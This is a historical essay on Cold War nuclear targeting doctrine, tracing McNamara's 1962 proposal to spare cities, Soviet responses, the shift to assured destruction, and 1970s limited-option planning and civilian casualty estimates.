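The officers argued that the attack would fail even if it came as a surprise. Strategic weapons were harder to hit than cities because there were many of them, and most were in underground bases or on submarines. American experts admitted that Soviet missiles were becoming more numerous and harder to locate. The officers also cited an article in which Henry Kissinger wrote that Polaris missiles were too inaccurate for such an attack.

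One of the fifteen, Colonel Valentin Larionov, made the case at more length with a co-author named Glagolev in the November 1963 issue of *International Affairs*. They wrote that missiles, bombers and submarines were dispersed, camouflaged, buried or under water, and that many were constantly moving. Bombers on airfields could take off almost at once. An attacker could not pinpoint all of these when his first missiles landed, let alone destroy them. He also could not use his whole force in the opening salvo, because his bombers would take hours to arrive and would give the attack away.

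The officers acknowledged that the United States was relying on satellites to observe Soviet territory, with cameras that could show objects two meters across. They wrote that the cameras would show 60-centimeter objects from a height of 500 kilometers some time between 1965 and 1970. But they doubted that political leaders would ever trust a plan built from fragments of such information. This distrust would reduce the strategy's political value even faster than its military value, because a general would find it increasingly hard to assure a president that the calculations were complete.

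That is a good argument, but McNamara had already accepted most of it, since his case for sparing cities assumed that some Soviet weapons would survive. The objection seriously weakens the case for trying to win by counterforce, but it hardly affects a bargain in which both sides hold weapons back. If anything, well-hidden Soviet missiles would have made such a bargain easier to keep.

This objection is also hard to reconcile with the one about towns, because a missile under the sea or on a forest road is not in a city. Both objections could hold for different weapons, but the officers did not say which weapons each one applied to.

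It is unclear how much of the hidden force existed in 1963. The officers credited the United States with 200 intercontinental missiles early that year, plus 144 missiles on submarines and 630 B-52 bombers. They gave no figures for their own side, and neither did anyone else in Moscow. Wolfe found only an ambiguous remark by Khrushchev in January 1963 about "80 to 120" missiles. If that was the size of the Soviet intercontinental force, American long-range missiles outnumbered it by about three or four to one. In February 1964 Marshal Krylov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, told the newspaper *Izvestiia* that they had "SUCH A QUANTITY" of missiles that they could destroy any aggressor, but he gave no number.

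According to Halpern, Soviet military leaders had grown less confident that they could retaliate. They saw American forces expanding quickly and the secrecy around their own gradually eroding. Larionov wrote that nobody could destroy the Soviet force in one blow. He was probably right that some of it would get through, but he also wanted to discourage the Americans from trying.

### Whether the Americans meant it

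The officers argued that a counterforce strategy could not work, and they also denied that the Americans intended to follow one. Elsewhere in the book they wrote that the "U.S. militarists" planned to use nuclear weapons above all against cities, the economy and "the peaceful population". In Goure's summary, they considered counterforce "eyewash".

The two positions are inconsistent. In their account of how the doctrine developed, the officers wrote that the Americans had run computer war games for several years and found that strikes on Soviet cities would leave Soviet forces free to destroy the United States, while strikes on those forces would reduce the damage. If so, an American commander who used his first weapons on cities would give up his best chance of protecting his own country.

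Soviet planners had good reason to expect that the United States would attack cities in a nuclear war. When Khrushchev and Sokolovsky answered McNamara in July 1962, SIOP-62 was still in force, so their suspicion was closer to the actual American war plan than his speech was. SIOP-63 allowed a president to spare cities or attack them, and Soviet planners could not have known from Moscow which he would choose.

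The Soviets could also call McNamara's hostage threat a plan to attack cities. In a sense it was, but they could prevent the attack by sparing American cities. The officers do not discuss this condition, the center of the proposal, in the passages that Goure and Wolfe reproduce.

The rejection may have been partly ideological. The officers expected a general war to be the final clash between two social systems, each seeking the complete defeat of the other. In such a war neither side would have anything to bargain about. They wrote that McNamara's doctrine was meant to preserve capitalism, but that "no strategy of whatever sort will save imperialism from destruction". Wolfe took this belief seriously as a cause of Soviet indifference to restraint, but thought the state of the Soviet missile force was perhaps a more compelling one.

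### Rules that suited the stronger side

The officers wrote that whether a country aims at forces or at cities depends largely on the type and number of its weapons. Inaccurate weapons are useless against small targets such as launch pads or airfields, and a country with too few weapons can use them only against large targets, like cities. The officers were explaining the American choice, but their explanation fits the Soviet position of 1963 better.

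An example with invented numbers shows how much the same rule can favor one side. Suppose two countries agree to fire only at each other's launchers. The stronger country has 1,000 missiles, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying a launcher. The weaker country has 100, each with a 10 percent chance, because its missiles are less accurate and the stronger country's launchers are better protected.

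If the stronger country fires first, it can send two missiles at each enemy launcher. The chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, so the attack destroys about 91 of the 100 launchers. The attacker still has 800 missiles to threaten cities with, and the victim has about nine. If the weaker country fires all its missiles first, it destroys about ten launchers and has none left. In either case, the weaker country ends up with few or no missiles against an enemy that still has hundreds.

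Without a rule sparing cities, the weaker country's 100 missiles could destroy dozens of them. That threat is its main means of preventing a war, and promising not to carry it out would make an attack look less risky to the other side. Wolfe thought this was why a government that knew it was weaker might claim to have no interest in ground rules. Soviet spokesmen insisted that the only proper subject for discussion was how to prevent a war. Wolfe pointed out that this ignored the possibility of a war that began by accident, without either side wanting it.

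Large warheads suited such a strategy because accuracy matters little against a city. The first edition of *Military Strategy* said that destroying the enemy's economy would require a large number of nuclear weapons. The officers dropped that statement from the second edition. Goure connected the change with the growing Soviet emphasis on very high-yield weapons, which would let the Soviet Union threaten American industry with fewer missiles.

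Yet the weaker country would also have the most to gain from restraint if war came anyway, because its cities would be exposed to an enemy with more than enough weapons to destroy them. A Soviet government could have rejected McNamara's rules in public for the sake of deterrence and quietly prepared to spare cities in case deterrence failed, but we cannot tell from its public statements whether it did.

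### What Soviet officers told one another

Halpern had better evidence, though all of it predates the Ann Arbor speech. His paper of 3 July 1962 draws on top-secret Soviet military publications from no later than the autumn of 1961. One was a "Special Collection" of articles, restricted to army commanders and above, in which senior officers argued freely with one another. Another, a bulletin for the missile troops, set out official doctrine. Neither contained war plans or numbers of missiles, and Halpern warned that some of his conclusions were controversial.

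His main conclusion was that the Soviet Union had adopted a doctrine of pre-emptive attack in 1961. In January of that year Colonel General Babadzhanyan, commander of the Odessa military district, wrote in the Special Collection that the West was deterred for now but would one day be able to deliver a crushing surprise blow. He argued that if it became evident that the enemy had decided on war, and diplomacy failed, Soviet forces should wreck the enemy's attack before it could begin. By July he was writing of a "first nuclear strike" as an accepted possibility. In October Marshal Malinovsky, the Defense Minister, told a party congress that the armed forces had to study how to break up an aggressor's plans with "a timely and devastating blow".

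Halpern described a Soviet policy of striking first, if necessary, in a crisis where an American attack seemed imminent. He found no sign that the Soviets meant to start a war without provocation.

When American editors read Malinovsky's words as a call for pre-emption, four Soviet officers who had contributed to *Military Strategy* replied in *Red Star* on 2 November 1963 that this was "a crude lie". But the book's second edition, published only weeks before, still included a version of Malinovsky's formula. It also added the claim that the Soviet "retaliatory" blow would considerably weaken the enemy's means of nuclear attack, though some enemy planes and missiles might "nevertheless be launched". Goure noted that this makes sense only if the retaliation arrives before the enemy has fired.

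So the officers were repeating what their own service had already concluded about itself when they told the Americans that counterforce required striking first. The official missile bulletin of July 1961 ranked targets for rockets with a range of 1,100 nautical miles, enough to reach Western Europe but not the United States. Enemy missile sites came first, followed by places that made or stored nuclear weapons, then airfields and naval bases. Wolfe found the same priorities in the public literature and thought them "strangely out of key" with the claim that an American counterforce strategy was impractical.

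The bulletin's list included no purely population targets, and Halpern found that almost nobody writing in the secret publications wanted to destroy cities indiscriminately. But further down, the list included centers of political administration and military industry, large factories and power stations, most of which would be in cities. A Soviet attack could have followed the list exactly without giving any American leader the impression that cities were being spared, because the result would have resembled SIOP-62. The absence of purely population targets therefore doesn't show that the Soviets had privately accepted McNamara's distinction.

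It is uncertain whether Soviet commanders had any choice of attacks. The officers wrote in 1963 that all the services would have to fight a nuclear war "according to a single plan". Wolfe thought this might mean there were no alternative plans, but he also quoted the officers as saying that war could take several forms, each requiring its own methods.

Pre-emption was a bigger obstacle to McNamara's proposal than the choice of targets. Many Western strategists believed that as American missiles became more numerous and harder to destroy, the Soviets would see less point in striking first. Halpern agreed that this made a planned Soviet attack less likely, but he expected it to make a Soviet first strike more likely in a crisis. The more powerful the American force, the less the Soviets could count on having any weapons left to fire after an American first strike, and the more attractive it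 became to fire before it. McNamara was buying Minuteman and Polaris missiles partly so that a president could wait before firing, but on Halpern's account they put pressure on Soviet commanders to fire early.

He also thought the Soviets would act before they had certain evidence, because it might arrive too late. Khrushchev, as Supreme High Commander, could probably give the order without consulting his colleagues.

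Larionov denied any intention to pre-empt, but his version allowed little more time. He wrote that radar would detect American missiles early in their flight and that Soviet forces could launch within minutes, before the first missile landed. A commander who launched then would not know whether the warheads would fall on Moscow or on an airfield in Siberia, so he could not tell whether the attack was meant to spare cities.

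### Seeming less humane

Although Soviet writers scorned the proposal, they disliked how the argument made them look. McNamara had said he wanted to spare civilians, and they had answered that they intended to hit military and civilian targets together. In *Red Star* in March 1963, a Colonel Morozov objected to a column by the journalist Joseph Alsop, Stewart's brother. Morozov wrote that American doctrine's emphasis on destroying military targets did not make it more humane than Soviet doctrine. Larionov and Glagolev went further that November, arguing that agreements on how to fight a nuclear war would "legalize" it, so refusing them was more humanitarian.

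The Soviet argument has some force, because a government that thinks it can keep a nuclear war tolerable may be quicker to enter one. But the argument does not help people in cities once a war has started, and Soviet doctrine offered them nothing else.

Wolfe found another possible sign of embarrassment in February 1964. On February 22, General Kurochkin wrote in *Moscow News*, an English-language paper, that the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to "turn to ashes the aggressor's bases, launching sites and military centers". He didn't mention cities, which was rare. The next day *Izvestiia* published the interview with Marshal Krylov, who spoke only of destroying cities. Foreign and Soviet readers were getting different accounts of what Soviet weapons would destroy, but two articles are too few to prove that this was deliberate.

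Soviet writers did hint at one kind of mutual restraint. Wolfe thought that if war broke out between other countries, perhaps West Germany and the states of Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union might not attack the United States as long as the United States did not attack it. Such a bargain would have suited Moscow much better than McNamara's, because it did not depend on accurate missiles or on distinguishing a base from the town beside it, and either government could see at once whether the other was keeping to it. It would have spared Soviet and American cities but would not have protected the Germans and Poles.

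## From sparing cities to assured destruction (1962 to 1968)

McNamara began to back away from his proposal within six months of announcing it. In a *Saturday Evening Post* interview in December 1962, Stewart Alsop asked him about the "no-cities" response. McNamara answered that the press had in some ways overplayed that part of the Ann Arbor speech. Sparing cities was "only one of a series of options", he said, and he wanted to be absolutely certain of having the others. Grogan (1962), an assistant to the CIA's director, distributed the interview inside the agency along with Alsop's article. Five years later, in the San Francisco address that circulates as *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (McNamara, 1967), McNamara told the public that deterrence meant "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor".

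### Allies with bombs of their own

Britain had a nuclear force in 1962 and France was building one. McNamara had argued at Ann Arbor that an ally acting alone could undermine the restraint he hoped for, and both governments took this as criticism of their nuclear forces. They had some reason to, because a rule against hitting cities would have left their small forces with little to threaten.

The argument soon had practical consequences for Britain. In his draft budget that November, McNamara proposed dropping Skybolt, a missile that bombers would launch in flight, and buying 100 extra Minuteman missiles by 1968 in place of 1,012 Skybolts. The Joint Chiefs objected in a memorandum of 20 November, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that Britain had rejected its own Blue Streak missile to join the Skybolt program. They cited a recommendation for 120 British bombers, 72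 of them with Skybolts, to operate in coordination with Strategic Air Command. Such a force was less independent than McNamara's warnings suggested. Washington still cancelled Skybolt in December, but it agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles, which helped an ally keep the kind of force McNamara had just argued against.

It is hard to tell how much of the allied anger was about cities. Kugler (1991) found in *The Great Strategy Debate* that the disputes of the early 1960s badly strained American relations with Britain, France and West Germany. France left NATO's military structure in 1966. But Kugler was describing disputes over the whole new American strategy, which included larger conventional armies. West Germany quarreled with Washington even though it had no nuclear weapons of its own to defend. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response", a strategy of resisting an attack with conventional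 forces for as long as possible and then using nuclear weapons in a controlled way. By then the allies had accepted McNamara's ideas about control, but not his objection to national nuclear forces.

### First strikes and force requests

Both Americans and Russians asked whether the proposal was a plan for a first strike. McNamara's aides told Alsop that a first strike might destroy nine-tenths of the Soviet force, but that the remaining tenth could still ruin the major cities of Europe and America. That is a good reason not to strike first, but the same weapons would still serve for a first strike or for retaliation.

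In a secret November memorandum that made McNamara's denials harder to believe, the Joint Chiefs called a first-strike capability "both feasible and desirable". They meant enough power to attack before the Soviets did and to cut Soviet retaliation so far that the United States came out with a "relative power advantage", though they agreed that complete protection was out of reach. They also liked the idea of threatening the Soviet population to end a war on American terms, once the Soviets had fired or lost most of their weapons. This was close to McNamara's use of cities as hostages, but the Chiefs wanted to keep it as an option "under pre-emptive circumstances", which was what the critics feared.

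The doctrine also gave the Air Force an argument for more weapons. Every new Soviet missile was a new target, so the number of American missiles needed to destroy Soviet forces had no natural limit. In 1961 McNamara had tried to find a middle course between "minimum deterrence", a force just large enough to destroy cities, and a "full first strike capability". He considered both extreme, and he rejected minimum deterrence because deterrence might fail and the country would then need to hit military targets. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended forces that could answer a nuclear attack by striking Soviet bomber bases and missile sites first. According to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor*, McNamara asked for 100 Minutemen in hardened silos, 50 mobile ones, six Polaris submarines and 92 Skybolts in the next budget.

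In November 1961, Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* that the armed services thought the program was too small and several of Kennedy's staff thought it was too big. The following March, McNamara (1962) was resisting an Air Force request for the RS-70, a very expensive aircraft that would search for and strike targets.

Later in 1962 McNamara explained to Kennedy why he would not buy the first-strike force that the Air Force wanted. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, he reasoned that in a war in 1968, an attack by the proposed force would leave the Soviets about 100 intercontinental missiles. If they fired these at cities, roughly 50 million Americans would die, even with protection from fallout. McNamara did not consider this acceptable, and Kennedy let his recommendation stand. McNamara had heard a similar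 conclusion before. Another State Department *Editorial Note* records that a team of Pentagon analysts briefed him on 26 January 1961, two weeks before he heard Kaufmann's case for sparing cities. They told him that attacking Soviet forces was not a reliable way to prevent unacceptable damage, even if the United States struck first.

### Harder targets, more fallout

In late 1962 the Soviet missile force was small and exposed. Its hundredth long-range missile had become operational only a few weeks before Alsop wrote. American forecasters had earlier expected 600 to 800 by then. But the Soviets were preparing to put missiles underground, as the Americans were already doing.

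Buried missiles made it much harder to spare civilians. Kaysen had counted on air bursts to limit fallout. But an attacker has to explode a warhead at ground level to destroy a missile in a hardened silo, and the explosion throws up a lot of radioactive debris. Alsop reported estimates that fallout alone would kill more than 70 million Americans in a war that spared the cities. With a national fallout shelter program, the deaths might fall to about 10 percent of the population. Alsop suggested to McNamara that the no-cities doctrine made sense only with such a program, and McNamara agreed.

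The Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces of the U.S. and USSR* (1964) supports this. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, led the study. His team considered a Soviet attack of 6,400 megatons on American military targets, avoiding those in or near major cities. With shelters for everyone, 90 percent of a forecast population of 210 million would survive. Without them, about 30 percent, or 63 million people, would die. An attack of 2,000 megatons aimed at the population would kill about a third of it even if everyone had shelter. An attack that spared the cities could therefore kill nearly as many unsheltered Americans as an attack on the cities would kill sheltered ones. The United States never built the full shelter program, which the team priced at $5.2 billion.

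In December 1963 McNamara told the NATO allies that a significant number of Soviet missiles were on submarines or mobile launchers, and that the alliance could not, for practical purposes, locate and attack them. Coleman reprints the secret briefing in *Robert McNamara's Report to NATO in December 1963*. McNamara said that whatever the alliance did, it would lose tens of millions of people in the United States and somewhat more in Western Europe, and that buying still more missiles would bring "rapidly diminishing returns". A later summary of the American force program, also from the National Security Archive, describes a Soviet force that was becoming able to survive an attack and retaliate, with two new intercontinental missiles entering service in a single year.

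The new Soviet missiles should have helped one half of the 1962 proposal, the bargain over cities, which works best when both sides have weapons that can survive a first strike. But they ruined the other half, the hope of protecting American cities by destroying Soviet weapons. McNamara could have kept the bargain and dropped most of the attack on Soviet weapons, but he stopped talking about either.

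### Assured destruction

Assured destruction is the ability to destroy an attacker's society even after absorbing its full attack. The government was using the term internally by August 1963, when *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963) defined it as near certainty, "under pessimistic assumptions and adverse conditions", of being able to destroy a "sufficient fraction" of Soviet industry and people. "Sufficient" meant enough to rule out a deliberate Soviet first strike. The document also contained an argument that fewer Minutemen than the Pentagon planned would be enough.

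McNamara gave different figures on different occasions. In December 1963 he told NATO that after the best surprise attack the Soviets could make, American forces could still kill more than 100 million people and destroy over half of Soviet industry. In late 1966 his example of unacceptable damage was the death of 20 to 30 percent of the population from blast and radiation. In San Francisco in 1967 he said that 400 weapons, averaging more than a megaton each, would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

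He explained the standard as damage so great that the attacker's society would be "no longer viable in twentieth-century terms". Nobody knew what percentage that was. The 1964 study suggests why the answer settled between a fifth and a third. Kent's team calculated how many Soviet people would die as the weight of an attack on their cities increased:

| Megatons delivered on Soviet cities | Share of Soviet population killed | Extra megatons for the last 10 points |
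|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | |
| 325 | 20% | 275 |
| 790 | 30% | 465 |
| 1,625 | 40% | 835 |
| About 5,500 | 50% | About 3,900 |

An attacker trying to kill a larger share of the population eventually runs out of large cities. The team forecast that even the 500 largest would hold less than 40 percent of the Soviet population in 1970, so to kill more than 30 percent the United States would have to start bombing small towns. Raising the share killed from 40 to 50 percent would take about eight times the megatonnage of raising it from 20 to 30 percent. A criterion of 20 to 30 percent therefore stopped about where further killing began to require much more megatonnage. The criterion was based on what American weapons could do efficiently, not on evidence of what a Soviet leader would find intolerable.

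According to this table, McNamara's 400 weapons would kill only a little over 20 percent of the population, not the third he claimed. But Kent's team assumed that the Soviets built fallout shelters for everyone, which would save about 22 percent of the population in its calculations. Without the shelters, McNamara's claim is plausible.

Leitenberg (2026) points out that planners can relatively easily set a level of damage that looks prohibitive, because they are matching weapons to a stable number of fixed, vulnerable targets. This made assured destruction useful in budget disputes. The Soviets could double their missile force in a few years, but the number of cities to target would stay about the same, so McNamara could now tell the Air Force how many weapons were enough.

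The weapons did not have to change, since Polaris submarines suited either policy. The policies differed in what Washington told Moscow. If any nuclear attack on the United States meant the certain end of Soviet society, a Soviet commander would gain nothing by sparing New York.

### What it would cost to save people

Damage limitation means reducing the harm a country would suffer in a nuclear war, by destroying enemy weapons, building missile defenses or providing shelters. To judge whether it was worth buying, Kent's team asked how much the United States would have to spend for a given share of Americans to survive if the Soviets spent a given sum on weapons to kill them.

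The team compared shelters, missile defense, bomber defense, anti-submarine forces and missiles for attacking Soviet bases. It divided the money so that the last dollar spent on each saved the same number of people. It also assumed the Soviets would adapt their attack to the defenses they faced.

Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, his memoir, goes through the main example. The Soviets spend $37 billion, of which $12 billion goes to intercontinental missiles, $16 billion to submarine missiles and $9 billion to bombers. For 70 percent of Americans to survive, the United States has to spend $28 billion:

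- $12.8 billion on missile defense
- about $6 billion on missiles for striking Soviet forces
- $5.2 billion on fallout shelters
- about $3 billion on bomber defense
- about $1 billion on anti-submarine forces

Dividing 28 by 37 gives about 0.76, which the study rounded to 0.8. For 90 percent to survive, the ratio was 1.7, so the cost would be about $63 billion. The extra $35 billion would save 42 million people.

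The team found that the ratios hardly changed with the size of the Soviet force. So if the Soviets spent another billion dollars, the United States would have to spend about $800 million to keep survival at 70 percent, or $1.7 billion to keep it at 90 percent. On these numbers, the United States could afford to compete at the 70 percent level. The study's summary was optimistic and said that the country could keep "a significant potential to limit damage" at reasonable cost.

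Kent remembered the lesson differently. He wrote that the published ratios were too low, and that the charts he showed McNamara had about 2 to 1 for 70 percent survival and probably 6 to 1 for 90 percent. At those ratios, the Soviets could cancel any American gain for half the money or less. McNamara said the United States would probably not win this race and should avoid it.

These higher ratios deserve some caution. Kent said the published figures had used the official exchange rate between the ruble and the dollar, but the Director of Defense Research and Engineering stated in 1964 that Soviet costs were dollar costs, as if American manufacturers had built the weapons. The study does contain ratios of 2.0 and 5.9 to 1, for what the *Soviets* would have to spend to save 60 and 80 percent of their own people from American retaliation. Kent was writing more than forty years later and may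 have mixed up the two sides, or the team may have revised its figures for the briefing. The published ratios are safer to use, and they support McNamara's conclusion for 90 percent survival but not for 70 percent.

Apart from the ratios, he told Kent that if 70 percent of the population survived, opponents of the program would point out that more than 60 million people would be dead. No one could easily defend spending $28 billion for that result.

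Even those figures were for a favorable case, a Soviet second strike launched after American missiles had hit Soviet bases and left only about 22 percent of the payload of the Soviet intercontinental missiles. If the Soviets fired first, at cities, about 29 million fewer people would survive, or about 14 percent of the population. Damage limitation worked best for the country that attacked first, as the Soviet officers had argued about counterforce a year earlier.

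Another Pentagon study, *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, was less gloomy. It found "substantial promise" in combining better weapons with better defenses, without a large increase in the budget. But that finding was for an attack started by the United States, against only one of the forces the Soviets might build. The analysts showed no calculations for a tougher Soviet force because it would keep a large ability to do damage whatever the United States did, though they thought such a force unlikely by 1970. McNamara assumed that the Soviets would respond to American spending, and this looked like the better assumption as Soviet missiles became better protected.

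According to Kent, McNamara concluded that the two governments should negotiate a treaty to curb nationwide missile defenses, which might lead to limits on offensive weapons. Kent also recalled that the Pentagon's main planning document for 1964 no longer listed limiting damage as an objective.

### What the plans still aimed at

In the 1960s, American declaratory policy (what the government said it would do with nuclear weapons) moved from sparing cities to destroying them, while employment policy (what its war plans provided for) changed much less.

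In December 1963, McNamara told the allies that American forces could destroy Soviet society and that there were also enough of them to assign weapons to every urgent Soviet military target that was open to attack. He had chosen the size of the force to do both. In San Francisco he emphasized the destruction of society, but he also said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, over five times the 400 that would destroy a third of the Soviet population. Some of the rest were insurance against losses in a surprise attack, but that was not their only purpose.

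The study that, by Kent's account, ended damage limitation as an official objective also strengthened the case for aiming at missile silos. The Pentagon had planned no warheads for this purpose because it reasoned that the United States would not strike first, so the silos would be empty by the time American missiles arrived. Kent showed that one warhead per silo was worth buying even if only a fifth of the silos still held missiles, and his superiors agreed to plan for one.

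The Air Force wanted two warheads for each silo. Its representative said that each warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, not the 60 percent Kent was using. Kent replied that the higher figure weakened the case for a second warhead. If the first has a 90 percent chance of destroying the silo, the second adds only 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percentage points. At Kent's figure, it adds 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 points. The representative complained to General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force Chief of Staff, that Kent was "selling the Air Force down the river". LeMay opened a meeting on the dispute by saying he intended to demote Kent to colonel, but he dropped the subject after hearing the arithmetic.

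Kent also told a story about the war plan in the mid-to-late 1960s, when American intelligence suspected the Soviets of building a missile defense system at about 40 sites around Tallinn, the capital of Estonia. Planners in Omaha assigned five warheads to each site, 200 in all. Analysts from McNamara's office called the number "ridiculous". Kent defended it by supposing an attack of 1,000 warheads against interceptors that each had an 80 percent chance of success. In that attack, 520 warheads would get through to their other targets if the United States ignored the sites, compared with 694 if it aimed 200 at them.

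The dispute was over how many weapons to use on a military target, and nobody seems to have questioned whether to attack it. A single defensive system was to receive 200 warheads, half the number McNamara said would destroy a third of the Soviet population. If the sites were where Kent remembered them, those warheads would have exploded around a capital city and still counted as counterforce.

So, at least in its choice of targets, the United States kept to the 1962 doctrine. It went on planning to attack Soviet forces and stopped publicizing the fact. But the offer to spare cities could not work in secret, because the Soviet government had to know about it to reciprocate. Even if later editions of the plan kept SIOP-63's options for holding back attacks on cities, a president who chose one would have had to explain it to Moscow in the middle of a nuclear war, after years of public warnings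 that any attack meant suicide.

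## Limited nuclear options and the dispute over civilian deaths (1969 to 1979)

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, he inherited a war plan with five major options, according to the National Security Archive. An interagency group reported in 1973 that the smallest option in recent editions of the plan used 2,500 warheads (*Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, Office of the Historian). A National Security Study Memorandum (NSSM) was a White House order for a study.

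The group found that the guidance for the plan still emphasized large attacks on Soviet nuclear forces and the destruction of war-supporting industry. Commanders overseas had contingency plans for limited use of nuclear weapons, and planners could have prepared small long-range strikes. But they had no national policy on what such strikes were meant to achieve.

In *Limited Nuclear War*, the physicists Drell and von Hippel (1976) recall Nixon emphasizing in 1970 that the United States needed options other than "massive retaliation" for answering a small and possibly accidental attack. By then the Soviet Union was also capable of assured destruction, so a threat to fire 2,500 warheads in reply to a few was hard to believe. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his National Security Adviser, wanted more than a way to answer an accidental attack. The National Security Archive describes the planning of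 these years as an effort to make nuclear weapons more useful politically and militarily.

Another reason for a new directive was that it should strengthen the case for nuclear arms programs in Congress. This argument appears in a memorandum intended for Nixon that Jan Lodal, a member of Kissinger's staff, sent Kissinger in December 1973, and which the Office of the Historian has published. The Air Force had used McNamara's doctrine for the same purpose a decade earlier.

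### What NSDM-242 ordered

Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) in early 1974. It directed the government to prepare a "wide range of limited nuclear employment options". A limited strike was supposed to show the enemy both how serious the situation was and a "desire to exercise restraint". The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) traces the directive to the NSSM 169 study, which Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had received well. Schlesinger issued instructions to the planners on 3 April in the *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1974).

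A review under President Carter, also published by the Office of the Historian, called NSDM-242 the first single national policy for using both strategic and theater nuclear forces. The reviewers thought the policy also gave civilian leaders a better chance to take part in nuclear planning.

Like McNamara's no-cities doctrine, a limited option could spare the enemy's cities and rely on the enemy to notice. But McNamara had called for a campaign against all of the enemy's vital nuclear capabilities, whereas a limited option might be a few warheads fired at an airfield to change a government's mind. Because the enemy would keep nearly all its weapons, it would feel less pressure to use them before losing them, but the strike would also do almost nothing to protect American cities from an enemy attack. NSDM-242 was closer to the small exchange that McNamara described in 1986 than to his 1962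 proposal.

McConnell (1980), in *The Interacting Evolution of Soviet and American Military Doctrines*, a paper for the Center for Naval Analyses, sees the two strategies as more alike. He points out that in both periods Washington did not expect to disarm the Soviet Union and counted on Soviet self-restraint. But a small strike would make restraint much easier.

### Schlesinger's case

Schlesinger announced the new policy on 10 January 1974, before Nixon had signed it. The Federation of American Scientists, a group active on arms control, called it a "quiet change" in strategy in an account headed "Counterforce Ten Years Later: Plus Ca Change". According to the National Security Archive, Schlesinger put his own emphasis on counterforce. That emphasis affected the whole debate that followed, because a strike meant as a signal requires only a few warheads, while an attack on a missile force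 requires hundreds or thousands of accurate ones.

In *Strategic Forces*, part of his annual report of 4 March, Schlesinger (1974) wrote that the United States needed options "other than suicide or surrender". A president who could only do nothing or launch a massive strike would face that choice after a limited Soviet attack. Schlesinger wanted "selective and discriminating options" in between.

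Schlesinger also warned about three new Soviet missiles. According to the text reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, they could raise the Soviet missile force's throw-weight, the load it can carry to its targets, from 6 or 7 million pounds to between 10 and 12 million. With better accuracy and several warheads on each missile, the Soviets might have around 7,000 warheads of one or two megatons on land-based missiles alone. He called the resulting one-sided threat to American missiles "impermissible".

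In Senate testimony the same day, he argued that strikes on military targets were fundamentally different from deliberate attacks on population. Striking military targets, he said, would make a limited war less likely to grow into a massive exchange. Because a president might actually order such strikes, they would also make American threats more credible and give the United States more leverage in a confrontation.

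His argument depended heavily on how many people a strike on military targets would kill. If it killed tens of millions, the victim might not care much where the attacker had aimed.

### The first estimate

Schlesinger told the senators that a Soviet counterforce strike might kill "hundreds of thousands" of Americans, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Several senators were skeptical, and Clifford Case of New Jersey asked for the basis of the figure. Schlesinger returned on 11 September with Pentagon computer calculations. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published that hearing as *Briefing on counterforce attacks* (1974).

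The Pentagon had assumed an attack on all 1,054 American intercontinental missiles, with a single one-megaton warhead for each silo. It estimated that about 800,000 civilians would die if people had and used extensive civil defenses. Schlesinger concluded that nobody could dismiss limited nuclear attacks as unlikely by assuming they would kill huge numbers of civilians.

The committee asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review the figures. OTA's panel, chaired by Jerome Wiesner of MIT, included Drell. In February 1975 the panel reported that the estimates were "substantially too low" because the Pentagon had paid too little attention to intermediate and long-term effects. It also objected that the imagined attack was "evidently not designed to maximize destruction" of American missiles. The panel said a real Soviet effort to do so would inflict massive damage on American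 society.

The second objection mattered more. A planner can always keep the estimate of deaths low by assuming a weak attack, but a Soviet leader has little reason to risk his country by launching one. The panel therefore asked the Pentagon to estimate how much military damage each attack would do, as well as how many people it would kill.

### How an attack on silos kills people downwind

A one-megaton explosion does its immediate damage by blast, heat and radiation within about ten miles. The Pentagon calculated that the blast from each one-megaton warhead used on a target near a populated place, such as a naval shipyard, would kill 50,000 to 100,000 people, even if the warhead exploded too high to cause local fallout. Fewer people lived near missile silos, so most deaths from an attack on them would come from fallout, which endangered people hundreds of miles away.

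According to Drell and von Hippel, an explosion near the ground melts or vaporizes thousands of tons of soil and rock and mixes them with the radioactive products of fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The fireball carries this debris up about eight miles. The larger particles fall within a day or so. For a one-megaton explosion, they take about eight hours on average, long enough for a wind of 20 miles an hour to carry them 160 miles.

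Radiation from fallout declines quickly at first and then slowly. It falls about sixteenfold with each tenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the products of one megaton of fission were spread evenly over 1,000 square miles, a person in the open would receive about 250 rems an hour ten hours after the explosion. A rem is a unit of radiation's biological effect. The rate would be about 15 rems an hour after four days and about one after 40 days. The Pentagon assumed that a dose of 450 rems within a few days would kill half the people who received it.

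Someone who stays outdoors from the tenth hour to the hundredth would receive a total of about 4,600 rems. The ground floor of an ordinary house lets in about a third of the radiation, so a person there would receive about 1,500 rems and almost certainly die. A good basement lets in about a fortieth, so someone who stayed in it would receive about 115 rems, which is below the threshold for radiation sickness.

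Analysts express this as a protection factor, which is 3 for the ground floor and 40 for the basement. The Pentagon's calculations assumed that about 60 percent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area, that the rest would have the protection of an average house, and that people would stay sheltered for 30 days. Nobody knew what people would really do, and halving the protection factors raised the estimated number of deaths by more than half.

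The height of the explosion mattered even more. Earlier accounts of attacks on silos had assumed that warheads would explode on the ground. The Pentagon now reported that an airburst at the best height, about 1,000 feet for a one-megaton warhead, was about as effective against a Minuteman silo as a surface burst. But a surface burst needs less precise placement, so an attacker who doubted his accuracy might prefer it. Other things being equal, surface bursts could cause four times as many fallout deaths as airbursts.

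Casualties depend on the fuzes an attacker chooses and also on the wind, which he cannot control. In one Pentagon calculation, casualties were three times higher with typical March winds than with typical June winds, because the fallout covered different towns.

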